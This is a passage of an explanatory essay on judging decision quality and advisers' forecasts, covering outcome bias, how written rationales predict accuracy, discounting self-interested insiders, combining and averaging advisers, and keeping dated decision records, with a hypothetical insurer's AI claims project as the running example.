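Readers of a medical story may suspect that the doctor knew more than the story says, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

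The last experiment most resembles choosing an adviser. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for them. The student and the classmate would each get $20 if the card drawn was red. In one version, the classmate had first drawn from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate had reasoned better, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch and drawing a red one is a reason to stay.

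Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, who each saw only one version. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they too rated successful decisions higher. Most of the others apparently saw nothing wrong with letting the outcome affect their rating.

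Baron and Hershey accept that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, because a disaster then makes it more likely that somebody ignored a warning. Outsiders who judge an AI company are usually in this position. The more they learn about what its leaders knew at the time, the less the result should affect their verdict.

### Reasoning that sounds good

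Judging decisions by their reasons instead of their results risks rewarding people for being persuasive. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) used machine learning to measure facial expression, tone of voice and choice of words in videos of start-up pitches. VoxEU's *Persuading investors*, the researchers' own summary, reports that an above-average score for positive delivery raised the chance of investment by 35%. Among the start-ups that received money, however, those with the more positive pitches did worse. Investors may have accepted weaker companies from founders they liked, which would produce this result even if warmth has nothing to do with ability.

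Written reasons are easier to compare with results. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) analysed almost 97,000 explanations that people wrote with their first forecast on a question. Some came from 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament and the rest from the Good Judgment Project.

The researchers trained software to recognise comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases. When the 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch was in 2017, which is a first step towards a base rate. A second program measured how much writers weighed conflicting views, using words like "however", and how much they added reasons for one view, using words like "moreover".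 The table shows how each feature correlated with accuracy.

| Feature of the explanations | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing conflicting views | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Piling up reasons for one view | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Length in words | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Tentative words such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Focus on the future | −0.09 | −0.21 |

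These correlations are modest. Of two forecasters, the one who uses comparison classes more often is also the more accurate about 56% of the time if the correlation is 0.18, and 60% of the time if it is 0.32. The higher correlation partly reflects working conditions, because training and teamwork improved both the forecasts and the explanations. The 2019 figures are therefore safer for comparing individuals.

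Self-reports again predicted accuracy less well than behaviour did. In the project's last season, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Their ticks had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of their explanations.

The project also told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed its guidelines, not on how accurate their forecasts were. Among trained people working alone, this group wrote 62 words per explanation, compared with 46 for those with the ordinary instructions, and was no more accurate. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied more than a thousand forecasters over ten months and concluded that holding people accountable for results has long-term benefits when conditions keep changing. An employer who rewards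 words like "however" in explanations will probably get more of them. The explanations studied also date from before 2020. Anyone can now have a language model write a balanced explanation that includes base rates, so the correlations are probably weaker today.

### What to check in a strategic decision

A large decision usually produces more documents than a forecast does. Suppose an insurer plans to spend $60 million on an AI system to handle claims, and an outsider can read the documents about the plan.

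The reasons in the file need a date, because people who know a result tend to remember having expected it. Dated reasons can also show that a success was lucky. If the insurer's managers expected the system to save money by reducing errors, and the savings came instead from a fall in computing prices, they were right to build it but for the wrong reason.

The file should state the probability that the plan succeeds and the probability of each step it depends on. Suppose the plan needs the software to work, the regulator to agree and the staff to cooperate, and the managers give each of these an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the plan has only about a 51% chance of success, so a file that also gives the plan 80% contains an error that anyone can find before the insurer spends any money.

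It should also compare the plan with alternatives, such as renting a system or waiting a year. When AI is getting cheaper quickly, waiting may be the best option, but it is also the one people inside the company are least likely to argue for.

Whether a bet is sound depends partly on its size relative to what the company can afford to lose. A 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it is a fine bet for a company that risks a tenth of its capital, but a company that stakes everything on five such bets in a row has an 8% chance of surviving. Situational Awareness lost its public portfolio because its positions were too large, whatever the merits of its ideas.

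Finally, the file should show how the managers changed their minds. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin that limits how much a sensible person's forecasts should move. If the first probability is p, then on average

sum of squared changes = p(1 − p),

counting the last move to 0 or 1 when the result is known. Managers who start at 60% have a budget of 0.24. If they go to 90% after a good demonstration, 40% after a bad one and 85% after another good one, and the project succeeds, their squared changes add up to 0.57. A single project can exceed its budget without anyone having made a mistake. An average well over budget on many forecasts means that people are overreacting to news, as most forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did. Forecasters who moved too much on one set of questions also tended to be less accurate on another, with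 a correlation of 0.30. Managers who never revise their forecasts, however much news arrives, are making the opposite mistake.

### Advisers with something to gain

People inside AI companies know more than outsiders, but they also profit from optimism about AI. Suppose the head of an AI company announces that its next model will be a great advance. The chance of hearing this is 95% if the claim is true and 85% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, which raises a prior probability of 20% to 22%. The announcement is very weak evidence because the head would probably have made it either way. Silence would be more informative because it is three times as likely if the model is not a great advance (15% against 5%). It would lower the probability from 20% to 8%.

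Suppose the same person says that the company's model is not reliable enough to handle insurance claims unsupervised. Saying this costs the company sales. There might be a 30% chance of hearing it if it is true and a 3% chance if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a prior of 20% to 71%.

The listener has to work out what the speaker stands to gain. A warning that a model is dangerously capable sounds like an admission, but it also advertises the model's ability, and it may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Many people who give such warnings are surely sincere, but their warnings are still weak evidence if an insincere company would say the same thing.

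A client can often learn more from insiders by asking for facts instead of conclusions. Inventing an error rate on a named test, or the phone number of a customer who uses the product, is riskier than feigning general optimism.

Insiders know more than outsiders, but their hopes can bias their forecasts enough to cancel that advantage. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study in which doctors who had worked on a clinical trial were no better than independent observers at predicting whether the treatment would work, and perhaps slightly worse. Intelligence analysts also have private information, but usually less reason to want a particular answer. Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, 2,013 of which used words such as "likely" that they could turn into numbers. Those 2,013 forecasts were very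 well calibrated and discriminated well between what happened and what did not, though they were underconfident. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that agencies are blamed both for false alarms and for threats they miss, which may explain the underconfidence.

Independent commentators have interests too. In Tetlock's early research, the political experts whom governments and journalists consulted most were more overconfident (correlation 0.33). One way to test an adviser for overconfidence is to include a question with no correct answer. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, people who skipped such questions were more accurate on the real ones (correlation 0.46).

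### Combining two advisers

The insurer wants to know whether AI will be able to handle 90% of its claims without human checks by the end of 2028. Similar past projects suggest a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The insurer asks Hana, who in the past has said yes to 80% of the things that happened and 20% of the things that did not. She says yes, which has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%.

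Luis has the same ratio and also says yes. If he used different evidence and his mistakes are unrelated to Hana's, the odds become 16 to 4, or 80%. But if both relied on the same demonstration by a software company, Luis was almost certain to say yes once Hana had, whether or not the software works. His answer then has a ratio near 1, and the probability stays at about 50%. The insurer would learn more by testing the software than by asking a third adviser who had seen the demonstration.

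Hana's ratio of 4 is only an estimate. Suppose it comes from ten questions. Five of the events happened and she said yes to four of them, and she said yes to one of the five that did not happen. Advisers like her typically say yes to 60% of the things that happen and 40% of those that don't, a ratio of 1.5. Ten tournament questions had a reliability of about 0.25, so shrinkage moves both of her rates three quarters of the way back to the group's:

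0.60 + 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.65

0.40 + 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.40) = 0.35.

Her ratio falls to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. The table shows how this changes the insurer's forecast, assuming Luis has a record of the same length.

| Who says yes | Records taken at face value (ratio 4) | Records of 32 questions (ratio 2.3) | Records of ten questions (ratio 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 50% | 37% | 32% |
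| Hana and Luis, independently | 80% | 58% | 46% |
| Hana and Luis, from one source | about 50% | about 37% | about 32% |

If all ten of Hana's questions had depended on a common factor such as the pace of AI progress, their reliability might be only 0.06. Her yes would then raise the probability from 20% to 28%, while a yes from a typical adviser with no record would raise it to 27%.

### When to average

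A client with many advisers can either average their forecasts or pick the best person. If one ordinary adviser has an error variance of 1, the formula for correlated bets gives an error variance of 0.37 for the average of ten equally good, unbiased advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. An outstanding adviser with an error variance of 0.25 would beat that average. But if a short record gives the client only an even chance of having picked that person, and the alternative is an ordinary adviser, the expected variance is 0.625. Averaging is clearly better in that case, which fits the large gain from taking the median in the existential-risk tournament. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten of them lowers the variance only to 0.91, so it is worth looking for someone even slightly better.

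A simple average also overcounts information that forecasters share. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom make the same forecast. If the 19 read the same report and say 20%, and the other forecaster has different evidence and says 60%, the average is 22%. Treating the 19 as a single source gives 40%.

Averaging works best when advisers have the same evidence and make different errors. It can give a badly wrong answer when their evidence differs. Suppose Hana and Luis each started from 20%, saw something the other had not, and moved to 50%. Their average is 50%, although the combined evidence supports 80%. Tournament organisers often correct for this by pushing the average away from 50%. The correction Atanasov and Himmelstein used turns 70% into 78%, but it would leave Hana and Luis at 50%. The insurer would have to ask each of them what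 they had seen.

### Whom to defer to

People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about whose judgment should count most. Some favour proven forecasters, because their skill has lasted for years and carried over to new subjects, and they rarely have a stake in the answer. Critics usually object that these forecasters' records consist of short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk, so the records do little to settle arguments about the distant future.

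People who would rather trust insiders reply that the decisive facts about AI are often not published for months. Deep knowledge can also help forecasters look decades ahead. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists outdid generalists in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not changes to borders. But insiders' conclusions are influenced by their interests. Their facts are easier to separate from those interests, and someone else can then weigh them.

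A third group would judge the arguments directly. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that tournaments need 30 or more questions to identify the best forecasters, which leaves little time for each. Some forecasters spent longer preparing a talk about their work than they spent on a typical question in a contest with large prizes. A company about to commit $60 million can give its decision more thought than that. Reasons are also more useful than a bare number when circumstances change. If the regulator rewrites its rules, a forecast of 46% won't help the insurer decide what to do next, but an explanation of how the forecast depended on the old rules might.

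Much of this dispute is about whether the client can tell a good argument from a persuasive one, and the client can test this. The insurer's staff could rate its advisers' written reasons before the results are known, then check whether the reasons they rated highly went with better forecasts. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take around 200 rated cases. If the ratings don't predict forecast accuracy, the staff should rely on track records. A team of engineers may well judge claims about software better than a board would, and if so, the engineers should give the arguments more weight.

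### What to record now

Anyone who wants to know in 2030 whose judgement was good has to start keeping records now. The insurer's entry for its AI system might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 11 January 2027 |
| Decision | Build a claims system for $60 million |
| Forecast | 46% that it handles 90% of claims without human checks by 31 December 2028 |
| Value if it works | $200 million in savings |
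| Main reason | Error rates in a trial halved within six months |
| Alternatives | Rent a system, or wait until 2028 |
| Most the company could lose | $60 million, 8% of its capital |
| Reason to stop | Error rate above 2% in the June 2027 trial |
| Dissent | The head of claims says 20% |

Someone outside the project should keep the entries, including those for plans that the company rejected. A plan's supporters and opponents should agree in advance how to measure its success. Tetlock and Mellers recommend this for intelligence agencies, whose political overseers would otherwise wait until after the event and choose the measure that suits them.

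One entry about one large decision will never provide much evidence of skill, so managers should also forecast smaller things that resolve sooner, such as error rates, prices and launch dates. A manager who records 20 such forecasts a year will have 60 after three years. If the forecasts are independent and as informative as tournament questions, that record has a reliability of about 0.65.

To limit outcome bias, reviewers can grade the file on a decision before they learn the result. They should look at successes as well as failures. Schoemaker and Tetlock describe a bank that scored its bad loans on several factors, traced large losses to clients who were in poor financial health or new to the bank, and used this to improve its lending. But a study of bad loans alone can't show how many good loans went to the same kinds of client, or how much profit the bank would lose by turning those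 clients away.

An adviser who works with secret information can keep the same kind of file and publish only a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. Years later, the adviser can release the text, and anyone can confirm that it existed when the fingerprint was published. To be fair, the adviser has to publish all the fingerprints in one numbered list and eventually release every entry. Otherwise, the adviser could fingerprint ten contradictory forecasts and release only the one that came true.
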